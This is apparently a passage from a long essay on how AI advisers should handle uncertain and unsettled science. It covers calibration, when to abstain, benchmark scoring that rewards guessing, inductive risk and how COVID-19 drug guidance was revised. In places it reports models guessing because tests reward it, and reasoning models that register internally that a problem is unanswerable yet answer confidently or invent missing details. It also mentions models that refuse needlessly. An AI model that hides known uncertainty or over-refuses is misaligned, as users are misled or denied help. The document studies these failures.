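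Calibration depends on the set of questions as well as on the model. Suppose a model gives 80% confidence to each of 1,000 answers, and 800 are right. Its calibration is perfect overall. But if 900 of the questions come from textbooks and the model gets 770 of those right, it gets only 30 of the other 100 right. A developer who reports only the overall figure won't notice that the model is overconfident on those 100 questions.

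Jenane, Walha and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Calibrated Uncertainty*, trained a small model on trivia using the Brier score. Its average calibration error on trivia fell from 42% to 16%, but its error on school mathematics problems, which it had not been trained on, was 33%, about the same as the 32% before training. A different training method, which taught the model to predict how much its own repeated answers would vary, reduced the error on mathematics to 3%. Calibration can therefore carry over from one type of question to another, but someone has to test whether it does.

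Going from quizzes to unsettled science is a bigger step because the source of the doubt changes. A quiz question has an answer, and a model that doesn't know it will often answer differently when asked again, so counting repeated answers works as a measure of the model's uncertainty. On an unsettled question, the count still measures only that, and not the uncertainty in the evidence. For example, the chance that the next large trial of masks will overturn earlier results depends on the quality of the earlier trials, which no quiz has tested.

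## Deciding when not to answer

Even an adviser with accurate confidence has to decide what to do when that confidence is low. It can decline to answer, which researchers call abstention. It may do so for different reasons, and the user needs to know which one applies.

### Three replies that look alike

An AI system that says "nobody knows" is making a claim about the whole field, not just admitting that it doesn't know the answer itself. A single good study can make that claim false, so the system should search for one before making it. When a system says "I won't say", it is declining to answer, often because of its developer's policy on a sensitive topic, and the user learns nothing about the evidence. A system that calls the science unclear because its developer wants to avoid the subject misleads users about the science, and some developers have written rules against such evasion.

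Sometimes an AI system should ask a question before it answers. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an owner who asks how much prednisone to give a dog that was prescribed 5 mg per kilogram. The dose is easy to calculate once the system knows the dog's weight.

An adviser with low confidence needs more information to choose its reply, and the pattern of its answers to a repeated question can help. Prabhudesai and colleagues asked GPT-3.5, now a very old model, the same questions 25 times each. When a question was ambiguous, the answers tended to cluster around two or more values. When it was about a car that doesn't exist, they spread out fairly evenly. The test included no unsettled scientific questions, so it doesn't show what pattern those would produce.

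### The threshold rule

Suppose a right answer scores 1 point, abstaining scores 0, and a wrong answer costs t/(1 − t) points, where t is a number between 0 and 1. An adviser that has a probability p of being right can expect this score from answering:

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t) = (p − t)/(1 − t)

The result is positive only when p is greater than t, so answering pays only when the adviser's confidence exceeds t.

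If t is 0.75, a wrong answer loses 3 points. An adviser that is 80% confident gains 0.2 points on average by answering, and one that is 70% confident loses 0.2. If t is 0.9, a wrong answer loses 9 points, and the adviser that is 80% confident loses 1 point on average. An adviser must then be more than 90% confident to gain on average by answering, and at 95% it gains half a point. With the same evidence, an adviser that is 80% confident should therefore answer when t is 0.75 and abstain when t is 0.9.

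The rule works only if the stated confidence is accurate. An adviser that claims 80% confidence but is right 60% of the time will answer when t is 0.75 and lose 0.6 points per answer on average.

In 1970, long before chatbots, the engineer C. K. Chow analysed the same idea in machines that read printed characters and could reject doubtful ones. If an error carries a penalty of 1 and a rejection carries a smaller penalty d, the machine should reject a character whenever its best guess has a probability below 1 − d. A rejection penalty of 0.25 gives the 75% threshold again.

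Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, proposed putting the rule into the questions that developers use to test models. Each question would tell the model to answer only if its confidence exceeds t, and state the penalty for a mistake. (Their paper gives the penalty for t = 0.75 as 2, but the correct figure is 3.)

### Tests that reward guessing

Most tests of language models give one point for a right answer and nothing for anything else. This is the threshold rule with t set to zero, so a model maximizes its score by always guessing. Kalai and colleagues examined ten widely used tests and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth could give some credit, but might score that reply below an answer with factual errors.

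A follow-up in *Nature*, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (2026), shows how this distorts rankings. On SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions, OpenAI's o4-mini got 20.6% right and 76.8% wrong. GPT-5-mini got 16.0% right and 20.8% wrong, and abstained on the other 63.2%. A ranking by accuracy puts o4-mini first. If a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong answer loses 3 and an abstention scores 0, GPT-5-mini is far ahead, averaging −0.46 to o4-mini's −2.10. Either model would have scored higher by abstaining on every question.

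Developers use such scores to choose between models and training methods, so Kalai and colleagues argue that models learn to guess from the tests. They tested a simple safeguard on four leading models of early 2026: the model answers twice and abstains if its answers disagree. The safeguard reduced errors in all four but also lowered accuracy, from 71% to 61% for Google's Gemini 3 Pro. A developer who looked only at accuracy would have rejected it. When the questions stated how abstentions and errors would count, a version of the safeguard improved every model's score. Without it, all four models scored below zero at the equivalent of t = 0.75 and t = 0.9, even though the questions stated the rule.

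This is good evidence that accuracy scores discourage a useful safeguard, but it doesn't establish how much of today's guessing those scores cause. Kalai and colleagues also concede that real users rarely state a threshold. For unsettled science, the scoring also needs to treat "nobody knows" as an answer rather than an abstention. It should earn the full point instead of zero when it is correct, and count as a mistake when somebody does know.

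### How expert bodies abstain

The US Preventive Services Task Force, a panel of independent experts, advises American doctors on screening and other preventive care. It recommends services graded A or B, suggests offering those graded C selectively, and advises against those graded D. When the evidence is missing, poor or conflicting, it issues an "I statement", meaning the evidence is insufficient to weigh benefits against harms. It issued one in April 2023 on skin examinations to screen for cancer in people without symptoms, as it had in 2009 and 2016.

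Doctors must still advise their patients when the US Preventive Services Task Force issues an I statement, which means the evidence is insufficient to recommend for or against a service. In 2009 Diana Petitti and colleagues described what the Task Force would report to help them: how much illness the service might prevent, what harm it might do, what it costs and what doctors currently do. The Task Force also tells doctors who offer the service anyway to make sure that patients understand the uncertainty. This is much more useful than "insufficient evidence" alone, and an AI adviser could easily do the same.

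WHO abstained in a different way over ivermectin, a cheap drug for parasitic worms. In 2020 an Australian laboratory found that it suppressed the COVID-19 virus in cell cultures, at concentrations far above those that normal doses produce in the body. By March 2021, WHO's guideline panel had 16 randomised trials with 2,407 patients. The trials were small and often flawed, and few patients had died in them. Their pooled results suggested about 14 deaths per 1,000 patients on the drug and 70 per 1,000 without it, but the panel rated the evidence as very low certainty. On 31 March WHO advised doctors to use ivermectin for COVID-19 only within clinical trials.

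The evidence soon got weaker. In July 2021 a preprint server withdrew an Egyptian study that had reported one of the largest benefits from ivermectin, after a medical student found copied text and implausible data. Larger trials followed, including the Brazilian TOGETHER trial, which gave 679 patients ivermectin and 679 a placebo. Hospital care or a long stay in an emergency unit was needed by 14.7% of the ivermectin group and 16.3% of the placebo group. The ratio of these rates was 0.90, with an interval from 0.70 to 1.16, so a modest benefit remained possible. In the American ACTIV-6 trial the drug did not speed up recovery. In the British PRINCIPLE trial, people taking it reported recovering about two days sooner, but they knew what they were taking, and it made no clear difference to hospital admissions or deaths. In November 2023 WHO recommended against ivermectin for patients whose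 illness was not severe.

These results don't prove that WHO was right in March 2021, since a cautious body will sometimes hold back a drug that works. But WHO's reasons were good at the time, and would have been even if the drug had later succeeded. WHO took no position on whether ivermectin worked, but clearly advised doctors not to prescribe it outside a trial. GRADE allows such a recommendation when more research could settle the question and is worth its cost.

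### Why abstention is not neutral

The main objection to abstaining is that people still have to act. Before the pandemic, American pharmacies dispensed about 3,600 ivermectin prescriptions a week; in one week of August 2021 they dispensed more than 88,000, according to the CDC. Each patient had to decide whether to take the drug, even if their adviser declined to answer. Abstaining can also affect what patients pay. American law requires most private insurers to pay in full for services that the US Preventive Services Task Force grades A or B, but not for those given an I statement, which means the evidence is insufficient.

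Suppose a user asks about a precaution that costs £2 and has a 40% chance of working. If it works, it lowers the user's risk of infection this winter from 20% to 15%; otherwise it has no effect. The user would pay £500 to avoid being infected, so a working precaution is worth 0.05 × £500 = £25 to them. The expected benefit is therefore 0.4 × £25 = £10, five times the cost.

An adviser that follows the threshold rule with t = 0.75 can't say whether the precaution works, because it is only 40% confident that it does and 60% confident that it doesn't. If the adviser says "there is insufficient evidence" and the user takes that as a no, the user loses £8 on average, because the precaution is worth buying at any chance of success above 2/25, or 8%. If it cost £15, the chance would have to be above 60%, and the user should decline. The threshold for stating a claim is thus separate from the threshold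 for acting on it, which depends on costs and benefits that the adviser may not know.

Supporters of ivermectin used much the same argument, since the drug was cheap, had a long safety record and might save lives. The argument is valid, but its result depends on the numbers. It was hard to justify a 40% chance from small, flawed trials, particularly when most of the old drugs doctors tried against COVID-19 were failing. There were also risks beyond the price of the pills. Some people took doses made for livestock, and calls to American poison centres about ivermectin rose to five times their usual level. In the example above, a 10% chance of a harm worth £100 would add £10 to the average cost, turning the £8 gain into a £2 loss.

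The objection is therefore a sound argument against staying silent, but not against withholding a verdict. An adviser that can't say whether a treatment works can still report roughly how likely it is to work, what it costs and what could go wrong.

### Who should set the threshold

Philosophers call the risk of harm from accepting a false claim or rejecting a true one inductive risk. Richard Rudner argued in 1953 that it forces scientists to make value judgements:

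1. Scientists accept and reject hypotheses as part of their work.
2. Evidence never proves a hypothesis completely.
3. A scientist who accepts one must therefore decide that the evidence is strong enough.
4. How strong it needs to be depends on how bad a mistake would be.

Rudner compared the claim that a drug does not contain a lethal amount of a toxic ingredient with the claim that a batch of belt buckles has no defects. People would demand more evidence for the claim about the drug because a mistake there would be morally worse.

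Heather Douglas extended the argument in 2000 to choices that scientists make long before they reach a conclusion. In studies of whether the pollutant dioxin causes cancer, pathologists had to decide whether borderline marks on slides of rat liver were tumours, and experts disagreed about the same slides. Counting doubtful cases as tumours risks needless regulation, while leaving them out could lead to avoidable deaths. Douglas holds that values may help decide how much evidence is enough, but can never be a reason to believe that a claim is true.

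Richard Jeffrey rejected Rudner's first premise in 1956, arguing that scientists need not accept or reject hypotheses because they can report a probability and let other people decide what to do. One hypothesis about a batch of vaccine may matter to several decisions with different stakes, so no single threshold for accepting it could suit them all. Rudner had anticipated this reply, and argued that a scientist who reports a probability of 70% has accepted the hypothesis that the probability is 70%. Jeffrey answered that having a degree of belief is different from accepting a claim about it. That seems right for a forecaster's private belief, but a published probability also depends on choices about which studies to trust, and Douglas's argument applies to those choices.

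Gregor Betz offered another defence in 2013. Scientists can weaken a claim until nobody could reasonably doubt it, for instance by giving a wide range or by saying that an outcome is possible. This leaves hardly any inductive risk. Katie Steele had already identified a difficulty for replies like Jeffrey's and Betz's. Advisers must often fit their beliefs into a coarse official scale such as the IPCC's. When a belief fits no category exactly, the adviser has to choose which way to err, and this choice again depends on what is at stake.

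In *Science and Policy in Extremis* (2021), Jonathan Birch applies this question to SAGE, which advised the UK government on COVID-19. He distinguishes "normatively light" advice, which recommends no policy, from "normatively heavy" advice, which does. He argues that scientists should normally give light advice, so that voters can hold politicians responsible for the decision, but that a grave emergency can justify heavy advice. Advice can mislead even when it recommends nothing. From SAGE's minutes for early 2020, Birch concludes that its main mistake was overreliance on one set of "reasonable worst-case" assumptions, not a preference for a particular strategy.

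An AI adviser usually doesn't know how serious a mistake would be for its user. If Rudner and Douglas are right, any fixed evidence threshold includes a guess about this, normally the developer's, applied to millions of people. The adviser should instead ask about the stakes or infer them from the question, and require more evidence where an error could do serious harm. If Jeffrey and Betz are right, it should report probabilities and ranges and let users apply their own thresholds. This respects users more, but it requires accurate probabilities and readers who understand them, and both are uncommon.

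Birch's view suggests combining probabilities with advice. For most questions the adviser can give the probability and explain how the decision depends on the user's situation: "If the cost is trivial to you, this is worth trying; if you take blood thinners, it isn't." But if someone describes crushing chest pain, the adviser should tell them to call an ambulance rather than give a probability. Birch's reason for light advice was democratic accountability, which doesn't apply to private health decisions. There is a similar reason to leave those decisions to the user, though, because the user will bear most of the consequences.

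### How often chatbots decline

Chatbots rarely declined to answer medical questions in a study that *BMJ Open* published in April 2026. Researchers put 50 health questions to each of five chatbots (ChatGPT, Gemini, Grok, Meta AI and DeepSeek), which refused only two of the 250 questions, according to the BMJ Group, the journal's publisher. Both refusals came from Meta AI, on anabolic steroids and alternative cancer treatments, and these topics suggest unwillingness to answer more than uncertainty about the answer. The chatbots gave their other answers confidently, with few caveats. Experts judged 49.6% of all responses problematic and 19.6% highly problematic, according to CIDRAP's *AI chatbots provide poor answers to medical questions half the time*.

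The questions had evidence-based answers that a good adviser would have given, so declining more often would not necessarily have been better. The chatbots' failure was sounding equally sure of their good and bad answers. The researchers wrote the questions to push the chatbots towards misinformation and asked them in February 2025, so the figures probably overstate how often today's systems go wrong in ordinary use.

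*AbstentionBench* covers a wider range of cases. Kirichenko and colleagues tested 20 models on 20 sets of questions, including more than 35,000 questions that a model should not answer definitively. Some of these have no known answer. Others rest on a false premise, leave out necessary details, are ambiguous, depend on personal opinion or concern events after the model's training. The models did well on questions with no known answer, and came close to perfect on one set. They did much worse on most other kinds, and almost never abstained on a set of medical cases with missing details. Larger models were hardly better than smaller ones.

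The good result on unknown answers is less reassuring than it looks, because such questions often contain words that signal the answer is unknown. They also tend to be questions nobody could answer, whereas masks and ivermectin have been the subject of many studies, so a model can easily find something definite to say about them.

Training models to reason at length made them worse at abstaining. Kirichenko and colleagues compared two reasoning models with the models they were built from, and found that abstention fell by 24% on average, even on mathematics and science. The reasoning models often invented the missing details, and frequently expressed doubt in their working but not in their final answers. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) similarly found that reasoning models registered internally that a problem had no solution but failed to say so. This fits the argument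 about guessing, since developers reward reasoning models for correct final answers during training. An instruction describing when to abstain helped, without causing many needless refusals. However, these models are now old, and some newer ones abstain too often.

### Needless refusals

A model that never answers makes no mistakes, so a fair test must also count the times it abstains unnecessarily. Wilcox, Gao and colleagues (2026) did this in *Arctic Questions, Missing Answers* with 194 multiple-choice questions drawn from Arctic research. Each question came in two versions. One offered the right answer, three wrong ones and the option to abstain, and the other replaced the right answer with a fourth wrong one. A model that knows the subject should answer the first version and abstain on the second.

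When the right answer was available, the eight models abstained 0% to 63% of the time. Removing that answer raised abstention by only 5 percentage points on average. The increase was statistically clear for just two models, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 and OpenAI's Astra, at about 11 points each. Abstention therefore depended much more on each model's general willingness to answer than on whether the right answer was available.

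Astra abstained most, but it was not necessarily the worst. Judging from the published scores, when the right answer was available, Astra chose it about 34% of the time and chose a wrong one only 3% of the time. GPT-5.6 Sol almost never abstained, and was right about 58% of the time and wrong about 42%. If a correct answer earns 1 point and mistakes carry no penalty, Sol scores much higher. If each mistake loses 3 points, Astra averages about 0.25 and Sol about −0.7. The two score the same when the penalty is about 0.6 points, which corresponds to a threshold of t = 0.375. Whether Astra refuses too much therefore depends on how serious an error is, as Rudner would have expected.

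Language models wrote and checked the test's questions, and no Arctic scientist reviewed any of them. Every question has an answer in a published paper, so the test measures how models handle their own ignorance. *Knowing When Not to Answer* points out that most scientific tests are built on the assumption that a model must always give a definite answer, even when the evidence is incomplete. A test of unsettled questions would need some questions whose correct answer is "nobody knows" and some that sound unsettled but have a known answer.

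### Training models to abstain

One way to train a model to abstain is to give it 1 point for a right answer, 0 for a wrong one, and some credit c in between for abstaining. This is the threshold rule with c in place of t, and Arora, Liu and colleagues (2026) found in *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully* that it often fails. In a maze task, a small network scored 0.4 for retreating to a safe square and 1 for reaching the goal. Within a few training steps it was retreating every time. Early in training, a network that reaches the goal less than 40% of the time scores higher by retreating, and once it always retreats, it has no successes to learn from. When the credit was 0.1, the network almost stopped retreating.

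Their solution was to change what the training maximises. If S is the chance of success and E the chance of an error, the new target is (1 − c) log S + c log(1 − E). As S approaches zero, its logarithm falls without limit, so the training keeps pushing the model to try. The drawback is that the new target can conflict with the threshold rule. Suppose a model has a fixed chance q of solving a problem. If q is at least c, the target is highest when the model always answers, as the rule requires. If q is below c, the target is highest when the model answers with probability (1 − c)/(1 − q), but the rule requires it to abstain every time. With c = 0.8 and q = 0.2, the model would attempt a quarter of such problems.

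Arora and colleagues trained one model at five levels of caution, each with its own wording, from advice to always attempt an answer to advice to avoid guessing. On problems from AIME, an American school mathematics contest, the most cautious setting reduced errors from 79.1% to 8.9%, while the share of correct answers fell by only 3.1 percentage points. The model had learned to recognise most of the problems it would get wrong and to adjust its caution to the instructions. An AI adviser trained this way could become more careful when a user explains that a mistake would be dangerous. But the experiments used small models on problems with known answers, so they taught the models to say "I don't know" but not to say that a question is unsettled.

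### Judging whether the evidence is enough

An adviser that can search or ask questions must decide, before answering, whether it has enough information. Li, Shung and Stadie (2026), in *Each Insufficient in Its Own Way*, trained models to make this judgement. They gave a model the same problem with different parts of the evidence, had it answer ten times from each part, and recorded how often it was right. They then trained the model to predict that success rate before answering. The prediction was the probability the model assigned to answering now rather than seeking more information.

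One case was a two-day-old boy who was vomiting bile and had not passed any stool. The correct diagnosis was Hirschsprung disease, in which part of the bowel lacks nerve cells. From the history alone, the model was right 20% of the time, but before training its confidence was 96%. With an X-ray showing a blockage, it was right 40% of the time and 99% confident. Only a biopsy could confirm the diagnosis, and once the result was added, the model was always right. After training, its confidence was about 50% with the history or the X-ray, and 97% with the biopsy. It was still too confident without the biopsy, but it had learned to be highly confident only when the evidence confirmed the diagnosis.

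Across four models and three sets of questions, the training reduced the Brier score by 20% to 60%. The improvement did not come simply from counting documents. On questions that needed three linked facts, one model was right just 6% of the time when it had only the first two, and the training lowered its confidence in those cases from 71% to 16%.

The method is limited for unsettled science because it requires a known answer. Li and colleagues call evidence sufficient when the model can reach that answer from it, which depends partly on what the model has memorized. For an open question, a developer could perhaps train the model on expert judgements instead. For example, the developer could show it the trials available in March 2021 and train it to predict whether a guideline panel would call them sufficient. The model would then learn the panel's standard of evidence, including any value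 judgements it contains.

### Answering in part

An adviser that can't answer a question fully can usually still give a partial answer. Kalai and colleagues suggest that a model should give the most useful response for which its confidence is above the threshold. For example, a model that is unsure of someone's exact birthday may still be able to say it is in autumn. This is close to Betz's advice to weaken a claim until it is safe. But a claim can be weakened too much. "Ivermectin may or may not help" is certainly true but useless, so the adviser should make the most specific claim it can support.

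Partial answers are also hard to test. *AbstentionBench* counts an answer as an abstention if it includes caveats or covers only part of the question. This is fair when the question has no definite answer, but it means a high score can reflect either careful partial answers or bare refusals. A better test would mark each claim separately and give credit for what the user learned.

A user who asked about ivermectin in April 2021 could have received a good partial answer: "Nobody knows yet whether it helps against COVID-19. The trials so far look favourable, but they are small and many have serious flaws, so WHO advises using it only in trials. Doctors have used it safely for years against parasites at the usual doses, but products made for animals can poison you. If you're ill now, your doctor may be able to tell you whether you can join a trial, and you shouldn't put off other care while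 you wait." This answer leaves open only whether the drug works, and it gives the user enough information to decide what to do.

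## Revising an answer when the evidence changes

A careful answer about ivermectin as a COVID-19 treatment in April 2021 needed rewriting by July, when a preprint server withdrew an Egyptian study of the drug. An AI system that answers unsettled questions will have to revise many of its answers, and it can err by revising them too readily or hardly at all.

### How far one result should move a belief

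Bayes' rule determines how much new evidence should change the odds that a claim is true. The new odds equal the old odds times the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the evidence if the claim is true divided by its probability if the claim is false. If someone gives a drug even odds of working (1:1), and a trial produces a result that is four times as likely if the drug works as if it doesn't, the odds become 4:1, a probability of 80%. Someone who started at 10% (1:9) should move to 4:9, or about 31%, so two people can respond correctly to the same trial and still disagree.

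The hard part is estimating the likelihood ratio, which depends on the study's size and quality and on exactly what the claim says. In 2020 RECOVERY, a large British trial of COVID-19 treatments, found that patients on the malaria drug hydroxychloroquine died at 1.09 times the rate of other patients, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.97 to 1.23. If such estimates follow a bell curve around the true value, this result was more than 100,000 times more likely if the drug did nothing than if it cut deaths by a fifth, but only about five times more likely than if it cut deaths by 5%. The trial should have ended almost anyone's belief in a large benefit, but someone with a good independent reason to expect a tiny benefit could still have given that possibility some weight.

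### Telling overreaction from learning

On most unsettled questions, nobody knows the correct likelihood ratio, so a tester can't check each revision directly. Augenblick and Rabin (2021), in *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, and Rational Updating*, showed how to detect bad updating from the stated probabilities alone. They measure movement as the sum of the squared changes in a forecaster's probability, and uncertainty at probability p as p(1 − p), which is 0.25 at 50% and zero at 0% or 100%. For a rational forecaster, the expected movement equals the expected fall in uncertainty, regardless of the subject or how the evidence arrives.

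The proof is short. For a move from p to q, the movement minus the fall in uncertainty is

(q − p)² − [p(1 − p) − q(1 − q)] = (2p − 1)(p − q)

On average, a rational forecaster's next belief equals the current one, because anyone who expects to be more confident tomorrow should be more confident today. The difference between the two, p − q, therefore averages zero, and so does the whole expression.

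A forecaster believes there is an 80% chance that a drug works. The next trial will come out favourable 80% of the time if the drug works and 20% of the time if it doesn't. The chance of a favourable result is therefore 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 68%. A favourable result would raise the belief to about 94%, and an unfavourable one would lower it to 50%. The expected movement, measured as the squared change in belief, is 0.68 × 0.020 + 0.32 × 0.09, or about 0.042. Uncertainty, measured as p(1 − p), would fall from 0.16 to 0.055 after a favourable result and rise to 0.25 after an unfavourable one, so the expected fall is 0.68 × 0.105 − 0.32 × 0.09, also about 0.042.

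Even without making a mistake, this forecaster has a 32% chance of losing everything gained from the earlier trial, so one reversal is no evidence of bad judgment.

Repeated reversals can show that an adviser is overreacting to evidence. If an adviser starts at 50% on a question that will eventually have an answer, the squared changes in its probability should add up to 0.25 on average. Each swing between 20% and 80% adds 0.36 and leaves the adviser no more certain than before. An adviser that averages several such swings per question over a hundred questions is overreacting, and a tester can establish this without knowing the subject. In extreme cases, a single question can be enough. In a 2019 draft, Augenblick and Rabin proved that a rational forecaster who starts at 50% has less than a 5% chance of a total above about 2.07, which six such swings would exceed.

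They also applied the test to more than 3,000 people who had forecast nearly 300 geopolitical events between 2011 and 2014. On average, these forecasters moved their estimates 20% more than their gain in certainty justified. Those who moved their estimates a lot on one event tended to do so on others, so overreaction seems to be partly a personal trait.

The test can't detect any mistake in a move that starts from even odds, because 2p − 1 is zero when p is 50%. It also registers random noise, such as the variation in a language model's stated probabilities between runs, as overreaction. *LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains* (2026) points out that if each stated probability contains random error with variance σ², every step adds 2σ² to the movement. With typical errors of 5 percentage points, twenty updates would add 0.1, or 40% of the total movement a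 rational forecaster starting at 50% should show.

Language models can revise their answers too much or too little. Those that Igoe and colleagues tested overreacted to laboratory results, but *Do Language Models Update their Forecasts with New Information?* (Yuan, Ding and Vlachos, 2025) found that models given news often changed their forecasts in the right direction but by much too little. The study compared the models with human forecasters on the site Metaculus in 1,613 cases, each pairing a question from the site with a news article. It tested small open models of up to 8 billion parameters. Software picked each article for its similarity to a forecaster's comment, so some articles may not have contained the news that led the humans to change their forecasts.

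*Martingale Score* (He, Shirado and colleagues, 2025) compared the beliefs models expressed at the start and end of their reasoning. The starting belief predicted the direction of the change, and a model that began by leaning towards a claim tended to end up leaning further. This happened on forecasts, moral and political arguments, and reviews of scientific papers. Where the true answer later became known, models that showed this pattern more strongly were less accurate. A model can thus become more committed to its first opinion as it reasons and still overreact to a result that someone shows it.

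### How a living guideline works

Expert bodies can revise official advice in public through living guidelines, which a panel re-examines continually and reissues in numbered versions as studies appear. Working with the non-profit MAGIC Evidence Ecosystem Foundation, WHO published the first version of its living guideline on drugs for COVID-19, which covered steroids, on 2 September 2020 and the fourteenth in November 2023.

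A team of reviewers searched continually for new trials and added them to a pooled analysis. New data triggered a recommendation, or a change to one, when there were enough randomised trials to analyse properly, the result was likely to change what doctors do, and the question mattered worldwide. A panel of clinicians, research-methods experts and former patients then reviewed the pooled results, rated the certainty of the evidence with GRADE, and judged what most patients would want. Each new version of WHO's recommendations carried a number and a date, listed what had changed, and explained the evidence behind each recommendation. Earlier versions stayed available, so readers could check what WHO had advised on any given day.

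An ordinary web page doesn't show which evidence led to a revision. When the CDC changed its page on airborne spread of COVID-19 in September 2020 and changed it back three days later, a visitor could not have learned from the new text alone which studies it was based on.

### Hydroxychloroquine

In early 2020, laboratory tests suggested that hydroxychloroquine could block the new coronavirus in cells. A French team reported in March that the virus cleared faster in 20 patients on the drug than in 16 without it. The trial was not randomised, and the team left out six treated patients who did not complete it, including one who died and three who went into intensive care. The journal retracted the paper in December 2024.

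On 28 March 2020 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorised emergency use of hydroxychloroquine and the related drug chloroquine for hospital patients who could not join a trial. American law required the FDA only to find it reasonable to believe that the drugs "may be effective" and that their likely benefits outweighed their risks.

On 22 May *The Lancet* published an analysis of 96,032 patients in 671 hospitals, using data from Surgisphere, a small American company. Patients on hydroxychloroquine appeared about a third more likely to die than similar patients without it. Three days later WHO announced that it had paused the hydroxychloroquine part of Solidarity, its international trial of COVID-19 treatments. Other researchers soon noticed impossible figures, including more COVID-19 deaths in Australian hospitals than the whole country had recorded. Surgisphere refused to give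 its full data to independent auditors. WHO restarted that part of the trial on 3 June, and *The Lancet* retracted the paper the next day.

RECOVERY's organisers announced on 5 June that hydroxychloroquine had shown no benefit. In their final figures, 421 of 1,561 patients on the drug died (27.0%), compared with 790 of 3,155 on usual care (25.0%). The FDA withdrew its authorisation on 15 June. WHO's living guideline added a strong recommendation against the drug on 17 December.

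An adviser that followed the headlines would have told users in late May that the drug was deadly, and in early June that nobody knew whether it was. Anyone who had raised their estimate of harm because of the Surgisphere paper should have returned it on 4 June to its 21 May level, since the paper had turned out to provide no evidence. This is hard because people forget their original estimates and withdrawn claims stay in circulation. *Science* magazine examined 200 articles from 2020 that cited Surgisphere's *Lancet* paper or another retracted paper based on its data, and found that more than half did not mention the retraction. Training a language model on those articles would expose it to the claim much more often than to the correction.

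### Remdesivir

The evidence on the antiviral drug remdesivir changed more slowly. An American trial of 1,062 hospital patients found that those on the drug recovered in a median of 10 days, compared with 15 on a placebo. Fewer patients on the drug died (11.4% against 15.2%), but this difference could have been due to chance. The FDA authorised emergency use on 1 May 2020.

On 15 October WHO released interim results from Solidarity, in which 301 of 2,743 patients on remdesivir had died, compared with 303 of 2,708 without it. A week later the FDA gave the drug full approval, relying mainly on the faster recovery in the American trial. On 20 November WHO issued a guideline advising against the drug for all hospital patients. Its panel had pooled four trials with 7,333 patients and put more weight on deaths, cost and the burden of giving an intravenous drug. In late November, remdesivir was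 therefore approved by the FDA but not recommended by WHO, and an AI system that mentioned only one of these facts would have misled its users.

WHO's recommendation was conditional. The panel wrote that the evidence did not prove that remdesivir had no benefit, and it supported further trials. WHO then changed its advice twice because of those trials. In a trial of 562 high-risk people who were not in hospital, 0.7% of those given a three-day course of the drug went into hospital or died within four weeks, compared with 5.3% of those given a placebo. In April 2022 WHO suggested the drug for patients like these.

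In May 2022 Solidarity's final results covered 8,275 patients. The overall ratio of death rates had barely moved, from 0.95 to 0.91, but the trial now had enough patients to look at groups separately. Among patients not yet on a ventilator, 11.9% died with remdesivir and 13.5% without it. The drug showed no benefit for those already on one. In September WHO suggested it for patients with severe COVID-19 and advised against it for the critically ill.

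### New data and earlier overstatement

To outsiders, experts seem to have changed their minds about both drugs. When judging whether a reversal reflects badly on the experts, it helps to check whether their earlier statement, as worded, is consistent with the new results. WHO's 2020 statement on remdesivir clearly is, because the panel had said that the drug might still help some patients, which it did.

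The FDA's wording on hydroxychloroquine also passes, because a drug that "may be effective" may turn out to be useless, although critics thought the evidence was too weak to support even that wording. Donald Trump's claim a week before the authorisation, that the drug taken with an antibiotic could be one of the "biggest game changers" in medicine, fails. WHO's "FACT" post about airborne spread fails for the same reason. WHO abandoned that position 21 months later by quietly editing a web page.

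Reversals of both kinds are common, and the speed of updating varies a great deal. In 2007 Kaveh Shojania and colleagues followed 100 systematic reviews and found that new evidence had made 23 of them out of date within two years, including seven that were out of date when they were published. Laura Martínez García and colleagues estimated in 2014 that about one in five recommendations in Spanish guidelines was out of date after three years. Living guidelines are updated faster, but not immediately. WHO took five weeks to respond to Solidarity's interim results on remdesivir, about four months to respond to the published trial in high-risk patients, and six months after RECOVERY's announcement to add a recommendation on hydroxychloroquine.

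How long advice lasts also depends on the evidence behind it. Mark Neuman and colleagues checked 619 of the firmest recommendations by American heart specialists against the next edition of the same guidelines. About 90% of those supported by several randomised trials remained, compared with about 74% of those based on opinion. An AI system could use such figures to tell users how likely a piece of advice is to change.

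Much less research covers how openly bodies announce their changes. In a 2023 preprint, Kelley Krohnert and colleagues listed 25 numerical errors in the CDC's statements about COVID-19 and found that the agency had at least partly corrected 13. The team, which included prominent critics of American pandemic policy, chose which errors to list, so the list is more a collection of examples than a measurement.

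### Applying revised advice

In *Large language models show systematic failures in incorporating evolving medical knowledge* (October 2026), Zeng, Zhan and colleagues tested whether giving an AI adviser the latest guideline is enough to keep its advice current. Their benchmark, ChronoEvo, contains 1,709 revisions to recommendations in clinical guidelines. They gave 14 models the old recommendation and evidence from the updated guideline, then asked for the current advice. OpenAI's GPT-5 graded each answer on whether it recognised the change, was clinically correct, and fully applied the revision.

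The strongest model, GPT-5.6 Sol, recognised 98.0% of the changes and fully applied 77.9%. The open models recognised 87% to 94% and fully applied 51% to 68%. Larger models did better on both measures, but within a model family the gap between recognising and applying hardly shrank with size. For example, an answer about remdesivir in late 2022 that reported WHO's new support for the drug but left out the exception for the critically ill would have counted as recognising the change without fully applying it.

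An incomplete answer can still be clinically correct. Sol's answers were clinically correct 91.6% of the time, so many of its omissions were minor. Two clinicians checked 300 answers from a much smaller model, Qwen3-4B, and found that 144 did not fully apply the revision and that 61 of those were clinically wrong. The clinicians graded somewhat more strictly than GPT-5, which suggests that the published rates of full application are slightly too high. GPT-5 helped build the benchmark as well as grade the answers, but grading the Qwen3-4B answers with a second model produced nearly the same gap.

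Zeng and colleagues also examined which outdated advice survived, again only in Qwen3-4B. When a revision had changed only the strength or certainty of a recommendation, 10.7% of answers kept outdated content, compared with 3.0% when the revision had added something new. Part of this difference is expected, because an addition makes less of the old advice outdated. The result is still concerning for unsettled science, where the treatment often stays the same and only the confidence in it changes, as when "we recommend" becomes "we suggest". Telling the model to prioritize the updated evidence reduced outdated content overall from 5.9% to 4.3%, but did not clearly raise the share of answers that fully applied the revision.

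ChronoEvo tests an easy version of the task because, unlike a chatbot answering from memory, the models did not have to find the new guideline or work out that the old one had lapsed.

### Being held back by an earlier answer

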